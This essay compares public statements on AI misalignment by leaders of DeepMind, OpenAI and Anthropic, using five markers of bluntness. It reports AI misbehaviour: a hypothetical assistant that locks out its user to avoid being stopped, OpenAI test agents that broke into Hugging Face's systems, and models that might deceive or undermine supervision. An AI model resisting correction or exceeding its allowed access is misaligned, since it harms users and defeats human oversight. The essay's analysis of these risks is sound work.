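# Do AI companies' chief scientists speak more bluntly about misaligned AI than their chief executives?

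## Who is being compared, and what counts as speaking bluntly about misaligned AI?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build many of the most capable AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Leaders of all three companies have warned publicly that systems like these could do catastrophic harm, including harm that nobody using them wanted. These leaders include chief executives, who run the companies, and chief scientists or people with similar titles, who direct the research.

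It is easy to suppose that the scientists are the franker ones, since they work closer to the systems and further from the investors. But counterexamples are not hard to find. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow the release of their most advanced models. Shane Legg, the cofounder of Google DeepMind who serves as its Chief AGI Scientist, thought the call "worth considering", according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On that occasion the chief executive asked for more than the scientist did. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most of the cognitive work people can do. Speakers define it differently.)

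### The four pairs

| Company | Technical leader | Chief executive | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Shane Legg, cofounder and Chief AGI Scientist | Demis Hassabis, cofounder | Until August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever, cofounder and chief scientist | Sam Altman | Until May 2024 |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist | Sam Altman | Since May 2024 |
| Anthropic | Jared Kaplan, cofounder and chief science officer | Dario Amodei, cofounder | Since 2021 |

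Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis led the lab until August 2026. Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) recounts that he then became its chairman and the chief scientist at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google DeepMind abolished the separate post of chief executive at the same time. The first pair is therefore historical, because Hassabis spoke as a chief executive only until August 2026 and now has "chief scientist" in his own title.

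Altman remained OpenAI's chief executive when its chief scientist changed in 2024. In a message published on 14 May, he told the company that Sutskever was leaving and that Pachocki would succeed him (OpenAI, 2024). Sutskever had played a key role in the board's brief removal of Altman six months earlier (The Irish Times, *OpenAI chief scientist is leaving the company*, 2024), so the two men's public remarks from that period come from people in open conflict. Pachocki had worked at OpenAI since 2017 and, as director of research, led the development of GPT-4. He is the only one of the four technical leaders who did not help found his company.

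Amodei was a vice president of research at OpenAI before he started Anthropic with Kaplan and five other former colleagues. Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, had worked for OpenAI as a research consultant. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) says he guides the long-term research agenda and oversees the development of new models. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) adds evaluating models and reducing risks from advanced systems to his responsibilities.

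A chief scientist generally picks research directions, oversees the building of new systems and helps test them. Legg's job focuses more on safety, since he leads the teams at Google DeepMind that work on the technical safety of AGI. When interviewers ask these scientists whether future AI will behave as intended, they are asking about the scientists' own work.

A chief executive is responsible for the research and also for revenue, investors, lawsuits, dealings with governments and the decision to put a model on sale. The weight of these duties varies, since Hassabis ran a lab inside Alphabet while Altman and Amodei head their own companies. Founding scientists can also have a large financial stake. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, each of its seven founders held shares worth more than $20 billion, according to the Forbes estimate in The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*.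 Kaplan is one of the seven, so a warning that lowered the share price would cost him about as much as it would cost Amodei.

### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

Suppose a woman tells a software assistant to keep her email inbox tidy while she is on holiday, and it deletes every message, including an unread letter from her bank. This is misalignment on a small scale, because an AI system pursued a goal, an empty inbox, that its makers did not intend. She is annoyed, but she can restore the messages and switch the assistant off.

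If she cannot, because the assistant has changed her password to stop anyone from interrupting the tidying, she has lost control of the assistant. When AI leaders speak of loss of control, they mean the same thing on a much larger scale, where people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, and most misaligned behaviour so far has been the kind that people notice and fix.

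In a different version of the story, a former colleague steals her password and orders the assistant to wipe the inbox. The letter from the bank is still lost, but this is misuse, because the assistant did what the person at the keyboard wanted. The remedy is better account security, whereas misalignment calls for a better-trained assistant.

A frightening warning about AI may have nothing to do with misalignment. A leader who says that terrorists could use AI to design a virus, or that criminals could use it to rob banks, is describing what people would do with AI that follows their instructions. In a December 2025 interview with the Guardian, as retold in Antena 3's *Anthropic avertizează că ne apropiem rapid de un moment critic pentru omenire*, Kaplan named loss of control as one risk and very capable AI falling into the wrong hands as another. Many speakers distinguish the two less carefully,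 so listeners have to work out which danger they mean.

Many statements by AI leaders since the summer of 2026 refer to one real case. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that the models had acted without malicious intent.

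### Five markers of bluntness

Readers disagree about what sounds blunt, and a grave tone can hide an empty sentence. Five tests help to keep the comparison honest. They are a reading aid made for this comparison, not a published scale, and they ask whether the speaker does any of the following:

- Names a mechanism, meaning a way in which the system would come to do harm. Kaplan did this in the Guardian interview when he described an AI that builds a smarter AI, which helps to build a smarter one still, until nobody knows where the process leads. (The usual name for this is recursive self-improvement.) "AI carries risks" does not pass.
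- States the worst outcome in plain words, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. "Serious societal disruption" does not pass.
- Gives a number or a date. Kaplan put the decision on whether to let AI systems train themselves between 2027 and 2030. Legg's forecast of a 50 per cent chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, which CNA also reports, is a weaker case, because it dates the technology and leaves the harm undated.
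- Admits that the speaker's own company lacks a solution. "The field has not solved this" is a milder thing to say than "we have not solved this", since it spreads the failure over everyone.
- Asks for something that would cost the speaker's company, for instance a pause, a slower release or a binding law with penalties. A general welcome for "sensible regulation" does not pass.

The markers do not add up to a score, and they should not carry equal weight. A speaker can describe a mechanism, mention extinction and offer a percentage in one conference talk without losing anything, and a high percentage may even bring the company attention. The last two markers are harder to meet for show, because customers and regulators can quote an admission that the company has no solution, and a request for a costly rule might be granted. A statement that meets only those two is therefore, in one important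 sense, blunter than one that meets only the first three.

None of the five markers tests whether a warning is true or whether the speaker believes it. A speaker can be blunt and mistaken. A speaker can also hold a grim view for good reasons but keep it private, and their public statements will then meet none of the markers.

### Why the statements need matching

Kaplan's interviews also show how easily a comparison can go wrong. Four months after the Guardian interview, he spoke to Sean Fischer of The Free Press about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had released to only about 40 corporations because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. Fischer's first question in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's New AI Model?* (2026) was how Mythos differed from earlier models, and whether it was more powerful and more dangerous. Kaplan replied that it continued a long trend of improvement and was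 the first Anthropic model with "very elite-level cybersecurity capabilities". His answer describes what the model can do, and the danger it points to is mostly misuse.

Kaplan seems more guarded than Amodei when that answer is compared with an essay by Amodei on losing control of AI, but blunter when the Guardian interview is compared with an Amodei remark on quarterly sales. Neither comparison is much evidence about the two men. The results differ because one interviewer asked about the future of AI and the other asked about a product.

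The remedy is to compare pairs of statements, one by the technical leader and one by the chief executive of the same company, made at about the same time and in similar settings. Date matters because the technology and the news change. Leaders who spoke about escaping AI agents in 2023 were speculating, but by August 2026 they were commenting on an event. Setting matters because a speaker has time to meet all five markers in a two-hour podcast but not in a short answer at a press conference, and because lawyers review testimony to a legislature beforehand.

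Few statements by chief scientists and chief executives are closely comparable. Chief executives give far more interviews, and journalists tend to ask them about business. If the two closest statements were made a year apart, or if one is a written essay and the other a spoken aside, any difference in bluntness supports only a weak conclusion.

### One sentence with nearly everyone's name on it

A statement that both members of a pair signed on the same terms would seem to be the ideal match, and one exists. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center confirmed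 the signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The four pairs contain seven people, because Altman appears in two. Six of them signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*: Hassabis, Legg, Altman, Sutskever, Amodei and Kaplan. The statement lists Hassabis and Amodei, who are researchers themselves, under "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures". Pachocki's name is not among the many hundreds displayed on the page, though a button there opens more. His absence means little in any case, because he did not become chief scientist until a year later, and a person may not sign out of disagreement or caution, or because they never saw the request.

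The sentence meets one of the five markers because it states the worst outcome, which was a significant thing for the head of an AI company to sign in 2023. But it doesn't specify a mechanism. Extinction might come from a misaligned system or from a plague that a person engineered with an obedient one, and a signatory could have had either in mind. In the accompanying press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, distinguished the two by listing malicious use among the immediate risks and then describing the threat that future AIs themselves could pose. However, the signatories put their names only to the sentence.

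The sentence also gives no probability or date, and it does not mention whether any signatory's company knows how to prevent the outcome. It requires no sacrifice from the signatories, since calling something a "global priority" binds nobody in particular. In March of the same year, the signatories of an open letter, including Elon Musk, had called for a six-month moratorium on developing more powerful systems, which would have been a serious setback for OpenAI. When Altman signed the shorter text, Fortune (2023) recalled his objection that the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

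The Center kept the statement short on purpose. It explains in the preamble that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might help. This worked, but the brevity also means we can't use the statement to compare how bluntly its signatories speak. For six leaders with different views and jobs to all accept it, it had to leave out whatever they would have said differently.

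The statement shows that by the middle of 2023 the chief executives of all three companies had publicly treated extinction as a risk worth acting on, so a later gap between scientist and executive cannot be explained by the executive having always dismissed the idea. The list of signatories is more useful for comparing companies than for comparing roles. Executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, but leaders from Meta had not, according to the press release.

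Signatories can describe the risk very differently. In August 2026, Fortune asked Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who had signed as its chief operating officer, how likely human extinction was. "It's not zero," she said, adding that anything more would be guesswork. Amodei, who signed the same sentence, has put the chance of the future going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, as Royle (2026) pointed out in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. Only Amodei gave a number, although "really, really badly" covers more than extinction.

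## Has Shane Legg spoken more openly than Demis Hassabis at DeepMind?

Legg gave numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction in June 2011, twelve years before he signed the 2023 statement. He was answering a questionnaire that an online interviewer was emailing to AI experts to find out how aware they were of the risks. DeepMind was about a year old, but the interviewer introduced Legg by his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, and did not mention the company.

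### Legg's answers in 2011

One question was about the probability of "negative/extremely negative consequences" as a result of "badly done AI." A note defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as human suffering.

Legg replied that the answer depended on definitions. He wrote that humanity will probably die out eventually and that technology will likely play a part, but he distinguished extinction within a million years from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. On the second, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

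The interviewer asked Legg for P(extinction | badly done AI), the probability of extinction if people build AI badly. The overall probability also depends on how likely they are to build it badly. If that chance were one in two, and well-built AI carried no risk, Legg's range of 5 to 50 per cent would fall to between 2.5 and 25 per cent. But he did not repeat the condition in his answer, and he may have meant the range as an overall figure. Either way, a range this wide is closer to an admission of ignorance than to a forecast, and quoting only the upper end misrepresents him.

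His other answers were less hedged. He called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. If a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of people, he thought "it would do so pretty efficiently", but he did not explain why it would decide to. He expected human engineers to take AI from human level to well beyond it, after which the machine would probably start to improve itself, at a speed nobody could predict.

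The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they attempt AGI. Legg saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He argued that nobody can make a thing safe without understanding what it is and how it will work, so safety theory done in advance would be "very shaky". One reader objected that researchers can study a range of possible designs, verify that the range is safe and only then explore it, all without building an AGI. Legg may have had good technical reasons for his view, but a plain yes would also have been awkward, because he had just helped to found DeepMind and it was attempting AGI.

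He wanted much more money spent on reducing the risk, but thought money alone would not help much because the bigger obstacle was cultural. He also worried that if mainstream researchers woke up late, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

These answers fully meet two of the five markers, because Legg stated the worst outcome and gave a number. They show that he was blunt early, but we would need Hassabis's reply to the same question to judge fairly whether Legg was blunter.

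### How Legg would align a superhuman system

In 2023, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* what it would take to align human-level and superhuman AI, that is, to make such systems act on the values people want them to have. Legg offered to describe either what DeepMind was doing or what he himself thought needed to be done, and Patel chose the second.

Legg said that trying to contain or limit a very capable system is "probably not a winning strategy", so the system must have good values from the outset. He doubted that current training methods would achieve this. Developers reward a model for answers that people, or other AI models, judge to be good. Legg compared this to training yourself out of a bad habit. He said it corrects the model's first reaction at a great many separate points and is "not likely to be a very robust solution".

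His alternative was to have the system deliberate, much as a careful person does before a hard ethical decision. It would list its possible actions and use its model of the world to predict the results of each. It would then judge those results against ethical principles that society had chosen, and take the most ethical option. People would question the system at length to test its grasp of ethics, check its reasoning, and keep monitoring its decisions after release.

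Patel objected that a system can understand ethics without caring about it. He asked what would make a model follow the principles its developers picked, since a model that has read Mao's books understands Maoist ethics too. Legg said that developers would have to specify the principles and then check that the system followed them as consistently as a group of human experts would. When Patel asked how the system would come to learn the right values, Legg said, "Yeah, that's the challenge." Legg also accepted that rewarding ethical-looking behaviour has "some dangerous aspects" after Patel suggested that it might teach a system to deceive.

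Some listeners complained online that Legg had skipped the hard part, which is giving an AI the right goals. They argued that a better model of the world and more reflection only make it more capable. One suspected that Legg either did not know what the alignment problem was or wanted viewers to think so. Others pointed out that Legg had thought about the subject for years, and argued that a system that reasons through the consequences of its actions might notice it was about to mislead its operators when a shallower safety check would not.

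The complaint seems about half right. Legg conceded that better reasoning is partly "a capabilities thing", but he also proposed a check on the values. That check works only if the reasoning people inspect is what drives the system's behaviour, and he didn't explain how to establish that.

Legg brought up the failure of containment without being asked. He did not bring up extinction or give a probability of disaster, and Patel did not ask him for either. His expectation for the next few years was "mostly a positive one", with some misuse.

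Legg was franker about his own company. Patel asked whether DeepMind had done more for AI safety or for AI capabilities. Legg said that this was hard to judge and that the company had always had a safety group. Its first safety hire, around 2013, would only work on safety part-time because he feared that giving up capabilities research would hurt his career. When pressed, Legg said, "I think we have accelerated capabilities". He then softened this by saying that much of the progress would probably have come before long anyway. The remark doesn't quite fit any of the five markers, but it is an uncomfortable admission for a founder who had worried about AGI safety since before he had a company.

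Patel also asked Legg whether a company should have to meet concrete safety benchmarks at each level of capability or else pause. Legg called the idea "a sensible thing to do" but "actually quite hard to do", and encouraged people to work on it. He had already said that his ideas on alignment were his own and not so much Google DeepMind's.

### The safety paper and the in-house podcast

Legg and his colleagues raised extinction again in April 2025, in a 145-page paper on Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety. They expected that AGI could pose a "potential risk of severe harm". According to Fortune (2025), they did not specify how AGI might lead to human extinction, and they spent most of the paper on steps that AI companies should take to reduce the threat.

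The paper's phrase "potential risk of severe harm" is mild compared with Legg's view in 2011, when he thought a hostile superintelligence would get rid of people efficiently. But the paper, like the 2023 statement, had to be acceptable to everyone who put their name to it, so it is weak evidence of how Legg would describe the risk on his own. It also shows little difference between the two men, since Hassabis was running the lab whose approach it described.

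Legg's next long public conversation was in December 2025 on Google DeepMind's own podcast, which Hannah Fry presents, in the episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). The episode's description lists his timelines, the effects of AGI on work and society, and "the extraordinary possibilities for human flourishing". It does not mention misalignment, although a chapter of nearly fourteen minutes is titled "Ethics of AGI", and ethics was central to his alignment proposal in 2023. The description is better evidence of how the company wanted to present its chief AGI scientist than of how frank he was.

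In those years both men predicted when human-level AI would arrive, and for a long time Legg's forecast was the more startling. In 2011 he gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance by 2028, and he has kept to that year. Hassabis told NBC News in March 2025 that AGI would probably take five to ten years, as Fortune noted, and he was still using that range in December. His estimate then moved quickly, from around 2030 in May 2026 to 2028 or 2029 in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

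Legg and Hassabis now forecast AGI for nearly the same date, but they mean different things by it. Legg's 2028 forecast is for "minimal" AGI, the lowest level on a scale he drew up. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* explains. Hassabis is arguably now the bolder forecaster because he expects a more capable system, though neither forecast includes a date for any harm.

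### Hassabis grows louder in 2026

At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Hassabis said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity is the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he said he had picked some of his terms because they were "a little bit provocative", in the hope that governments and economists would prepare with more urgency. He may believe everything he said, but because he chose some terms for their effect, his tone may not be a reliable guide to his beliefs.

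He was vaguer in that interview about what might go wrong. Asked about recursive self-improvement, he said that all the leading labs were "quite focused on that" and that "there are also risks with that type of system", but he did not say which risks.

His July proposal was much more concrete. In an essay titled *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called on the United States to set up a body to test the most advanced AI models. His template was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices Wall Street with the industry's money and under government oversight. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* sets out how the plan would work:

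- AI companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.
- Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and for "deception".
- Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become a condition of deployment in the American market, wherever a model came from and whether or not it was open-source.
- Independent experts would hold a majority on the board.
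- If the dangers mounted, the body could coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

This meets the marker for a costly request, because a failed test could keep Gemini off Google's home market. Nothing Legg said in 2011 or 2023 meets it. But the cost is smaller than it first appears, because rivals would face the same tests and Hassabis expected the "frontier" label to be a "prestige kind of asset". A predictable test might also suit Google better than a sudden restriction. A month earlier, an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release.

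Much of the danger Hassabis described was also misuse. He warned that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have cyber capabilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. Misalignment came up in the tests for deception and in a broader worry, which Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* summarises, that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding while self-improving systems were getting closer.

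Hassabis made this proposal while he was still chief executive, so his later titles can't explain it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the restructuring that moved him out of the post on 5 August followed model delays and several high-profile departures.

### Two replies to one essay

The best comparison between the two men comes from September 2026, when both responded within four days to Amodei's essay on slowing the pace of frontier AI. Hassabis wrote on X that it "points towards the right path forward". He said the details needed work "but the direction is correct", according to The Tribune's *Direction is correct*. Legg told the Financial Times that the call was "interesting directionally" and worth considering, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

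Hassabis committed himself further than Legg, since "correct" expresses agreement and "interesting" does not, but the difference is small. Legg also said that AI was advancing very fast and that the industry could not allow capabilities to run ahead of safety measures, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. Like Hassabis, he wanted more discussion of how a slowdown would work. Hassabis also chose his words for a post about the essay, while Legg was giving an interview to launch an institute.

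Legg and Hassabis, with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, direct the new DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. In their joint launch essay, the three named "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" among their concerns. This is more specific than the 2023 sentence on extinction, since it gives both a danger and how it could arise, but readers can't tell from a joint essay which director would have gone further alone.

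Legg is also the institute's managing editor. According to 凤凰网科技, the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan used one of its first essays to criticise OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in how openly it displays its reasoning. They argued that competition weakens companies' motive to keep reasoning visible and that regulation could help. Legg's 2023 plan relied on visible reasoning, so the subject is close to his own, but publishing sharp criticism of a competitor's model is easier than publishing it about Gemini.

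Hassabis returned to the subject on 14 October at an AI summit in Dublin, where he called recent hacks by AI agents "early warning shots", according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*. He said the incidents had not been major because the systems were not yet very powerful, but that they could become major in the next year or two without more work on security. Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* describes him as optimistic overall and reports that he urged companies and governments to build secure, isolated environments for testing agents.

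Legg had told Patel three years earlier that containment would probably fail. The two positions are compatible, since Hassabis was talking about testing today's agents and Legg about far more capable systems. But Legg was blunter about the technical difficulty. Hassabis described a security problem that more work could fix, while Legg expected an obvious remedy to fail for the kind of system his company was trying to build.

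The table applies the markers to what each man said on his own account.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Markers met |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | Legg, written questionnaire | Worst outcome; number; mechanism in part |
| 2023 | Legg, podcast interview | Mechanism in part; admission in part |
| May 2026 | Hassabis, press interview | None in full |
| July 2026 | Hassabis, essay and press interview | Costly request; date, mainly for misuse; mechanism in part |
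| September 2026 | Hassabis, post on X | Costly request, by endorsing Amodei's |
| September 2026 | Legg, newspaper interview | None in full |
| October 2026 | Hassabis, conference remarks | Date |

Legg's entries are strongest on how bad the outcome could be and how hard it is to prevent. Hassabis's entries, which all date from the same six months of 2026, are strongest on what the industry should do about it. He has also tempered these statements, saying in an October profile that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". The Free Press Journal saw that remark as in tension with his Dublin warning. It fits better with the July plan, which would make the tests compulsory only after a voluntary trial.

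### Why Legg might have become quieter

Google's ownership of DeepMind is one possible explanation. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported $650 million, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). In 2011 Legg was answering emails as a researcher and a founder of a small private firm. By 2023 he was a senior figure in one of the world's largest listed companies, where a remark about extinction could trouble investors and lawyers, so it would be natural for him to take more care.

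Google's ownership may have made Legg more careful, but this is an inference, and there are two reasons to doubt it. First, the interview questions changed as well as the lab's owner. The 2011 interviewer asked Legg for the chance of extinction, while Patel asked him how to prevent a disaster, so Legg might have given the same range in 2023 if asked. Second, Google's ownership did not stop Hassabis, the lab's chief executive, from publicly proposing a body that could slow the whole industry down, even though he had more responsibility for Google's products than Legg did.

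The founders may also have simply divided the work, though this too is inference. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* quotes an August 2026 memo in which Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees that Hassabis "has been spending a lot of his time engaging externally". Pichai wanted him to give his full attention to "actively shaping the future of AGI". Legg appears in public much less. Besides the interviews already described, he discussed how to build AGI safely with the head of TED in October 2023, in *The transformative potential of AGI* (Legg and Anderson, 2023).

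If the founders did divide the work this way, counting markers favours Hassabis. Someone who speaks every few weeks has more chances to say something that meets a marker, and to have journalists report it, than someone who gives one long interview a year.

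## Did Ilya Sutskever speak more openly than Sam Altman at OpenAI, and what changed when he became a chief executive?

Altman, like Hassabis, has appeared in public far more often than the scientist he worked with, so a simple count of warnings would favour him too. Regardless of the count, two posts he published on his personal blog in 2015, before OpenAI existed, are as stark as anything Sutskever later wrote or signed.

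### What Altman wrote in 2015

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

Altman also explained clearly how a misaligned machine could wipe people out. He argued that most goals could make use of resources that people are using. A machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" might therefore kill us while pursuing something else, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing the bacteria ill. Developers typically give a program a score to maximise, and Altman had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often do so in ways nobody predicted. He wrote that surviving such a machine "may not be possible."

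In his second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman wanted governments to regulate AI development, in America through a new agency. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, regulators could require them to work on computers with no network connection, have a person approve each round of self-improvement and let outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted these measures would stop anything except accidental errors. He also wanted the first superhuman system to operate under a rule against harming humanity, but admitted, "We currently don't know how to implement any of this".

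The posts meet the markers for a mechanism and for the worst outcome. They give no useful date, because Altman found it hard to have a strong opinion on whether such a machine was ten or a hundred years away. The two harder markers barely apply, because he had no AI company whose failings he could admit or whose costs he could raise. When a contributor to the forum LessWrong reposted both texts in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, one reader thought they were an honest guide to his views because he had no such company when he wrote them. The posts may not have been wholly his own work, since he thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" Amodei.

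### Altman's shorter warnings in 2023

By January 2023, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Microsoft was investing a reported $10 billion more in the company. At a venture capital event in San Francisco that month, Altman said the worst case was "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*).

His next remarks in the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* change the meaning. He says that in the short term he is more worried about "an accidental misuse case", and that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil". He had said much the same about evil machines in 2015, but then explained how an indifferent machine could kill everyone. In 2023 he turned to misuse instead, and remarked that people who had long worried about AI safety revealed a lot about themselves in how they described AGI.

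Altman said the importance of alignment work was impossible to overstate, wanted "much much more" of it, and said AGI needed its own safety processes because irreversible situations were so easy to imagine. But he argued that making systems more capable and making them safer were "almost the same thing", since progress on one had helped the other. A reader of the transcript objected that a weak system was never going to kill anyone. On this view, what matters is how safe a system is by the time it could, and reaching that point sooner doesn't help. The objection seems right about the most dangerous systems, even if Altman was right about the chatbots of the day.

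Some of Altman's starkest lines are also easy to disown. Shin (2023), a collection of his worries about AI for Fortune, opens with his remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Shin judged the remark at least partly a joke.

Altman was more careful before a Senate committee in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman answered about jobs. When another witness pointed out that he had not named his worst fear, he said it was that the industry would do significant harm to the world. He was more concrete about policy, proposing an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw the licence. This would have constrained OpenAI,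 but also any newcomer trying to catch up.

Less than a week later, Altman and Sutskever signed the same forecast. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023), they published a joint article with Greg Brockman, another cofounder, saying that AI could surpass human abilities within ten years.

### The superalignment announcement

Sutskever's bluntest public text was *Introducing Superalignment*, published on OpenAI's website on 5 July 2023. He wrote it with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, to announce a new team that the two would lead. They warned that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". They believed it could arrive that decade, and wrote that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI".

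Their reasoning starts from the training method that Legg also doubted, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. The method works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of code that no person can follow, the raters can't tell whether the software does what they asked, so training on their ratings stops teaching the model to behave as they intend. Sutskever and Leike concluded that existing techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". In a footnote, they added that a model might learn to detect supervision during training and undermine it.

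Their plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on a vast amount of computing power. Getting there would take three kinds of work:

- AI systems would help people to judge answers that people cannot judge alone.
- Automated searches would look for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model.
- Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models, to find out whether their tests caught them.

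In July 2023, they gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

This is the only statement by either man from those years that meets all five markers, if pledging the company's own computers counts as a costly request. The most striking part is the admission, which OpenAI made while it was selling ChatGPT. The "we" in it could mean the whole field, but the next sentence is about "our current techniques".

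This frankness may not all be Sutskever's. He had a co-author who worked on alignment full-time. The text was also a recruitment notice, and an important unsolved problem is a good way to attract ambitious researchers. He and his co-author called the problem "tractable" and were optimistic that a concerted effort would solve it. Altman ran the company that published the text, so he presumably accepted the admission even if he didn't write it.

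Sutskever was milder when he spoke for himself in a 25-minute interview published on 17 July, about seven minutes of which concerned safety. *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* transcribes that part and notes that its emphasis differs from the announcement's. Sutskever addressed human control of a superintelligent system only by comparing it to keeping a nuclear reactor from melting down.

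In October, according to Fortune (2023), Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that his new focus was preventing a superintelligence from going rogue. In a passage that Business Insider quotes, he also asked, "Once you overcome the challenge of rogue AI, then what?" and wondered whether there would be room for human beings at all. He raised the possibility that people would merge with AI, which Altman had mentioned in 2015 as the most optimistic version of the future. In a TED talk recorded on 17 October, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, Sutskever (2023) made what the organisers describe as an "optimistic case" that unprecedented collaboration would keep AGI safe.

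| Date | Speaker and setting | Markers met |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman, personal blog | Mechanism; worst outcome |
| January 2023 | Altman, live interview | Worst outcome |
| May 2023 | Altman, Senate testimony | Costly request |
| July 2023 | Sutskever and Leike, company announcement | All five, counting the pledge |
| October 2023 | Sutskever, magazine interview | Worst outcome in part |

Altman and Sutskever hardly differ on how bad things could get. Altman once explained why a machine's goals might endanger people, and Sutskever and Leike once explained why current training might fail to correct those goals. The main difference in 2023 is that Sutskever put his name to a statement that nobody yet knew how to control the AI OpenAI was trying to build, while Altman told audiences that AI could end humanity and that more safety work was needed.

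The setting explains some of this. The announcement was a prepared text on a single subject, while Altman's remarks in January were part of a long conversation about ChatGPT, schools and start-ups. In what they told journalists that year, Altman was blunter about the outcome and Sutskever kept closer to misalignment. Altman also spent weeks that summer meeting politicians and speaking to packed halls, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears*, a repost of the magazine's profile. Sutskever "doesn't give a lot of interviews", so each of his remarks counts for more in a comparison.

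### What became of the pledge

OpenAI does not seem to have kept its promise on computing power. Half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work all told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent. One said nobody had settled whether the figure meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first with most of it in the last year.

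Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team shortly afterwards, less than a year into its four-year programme. Two years later he still considered the team's work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026).

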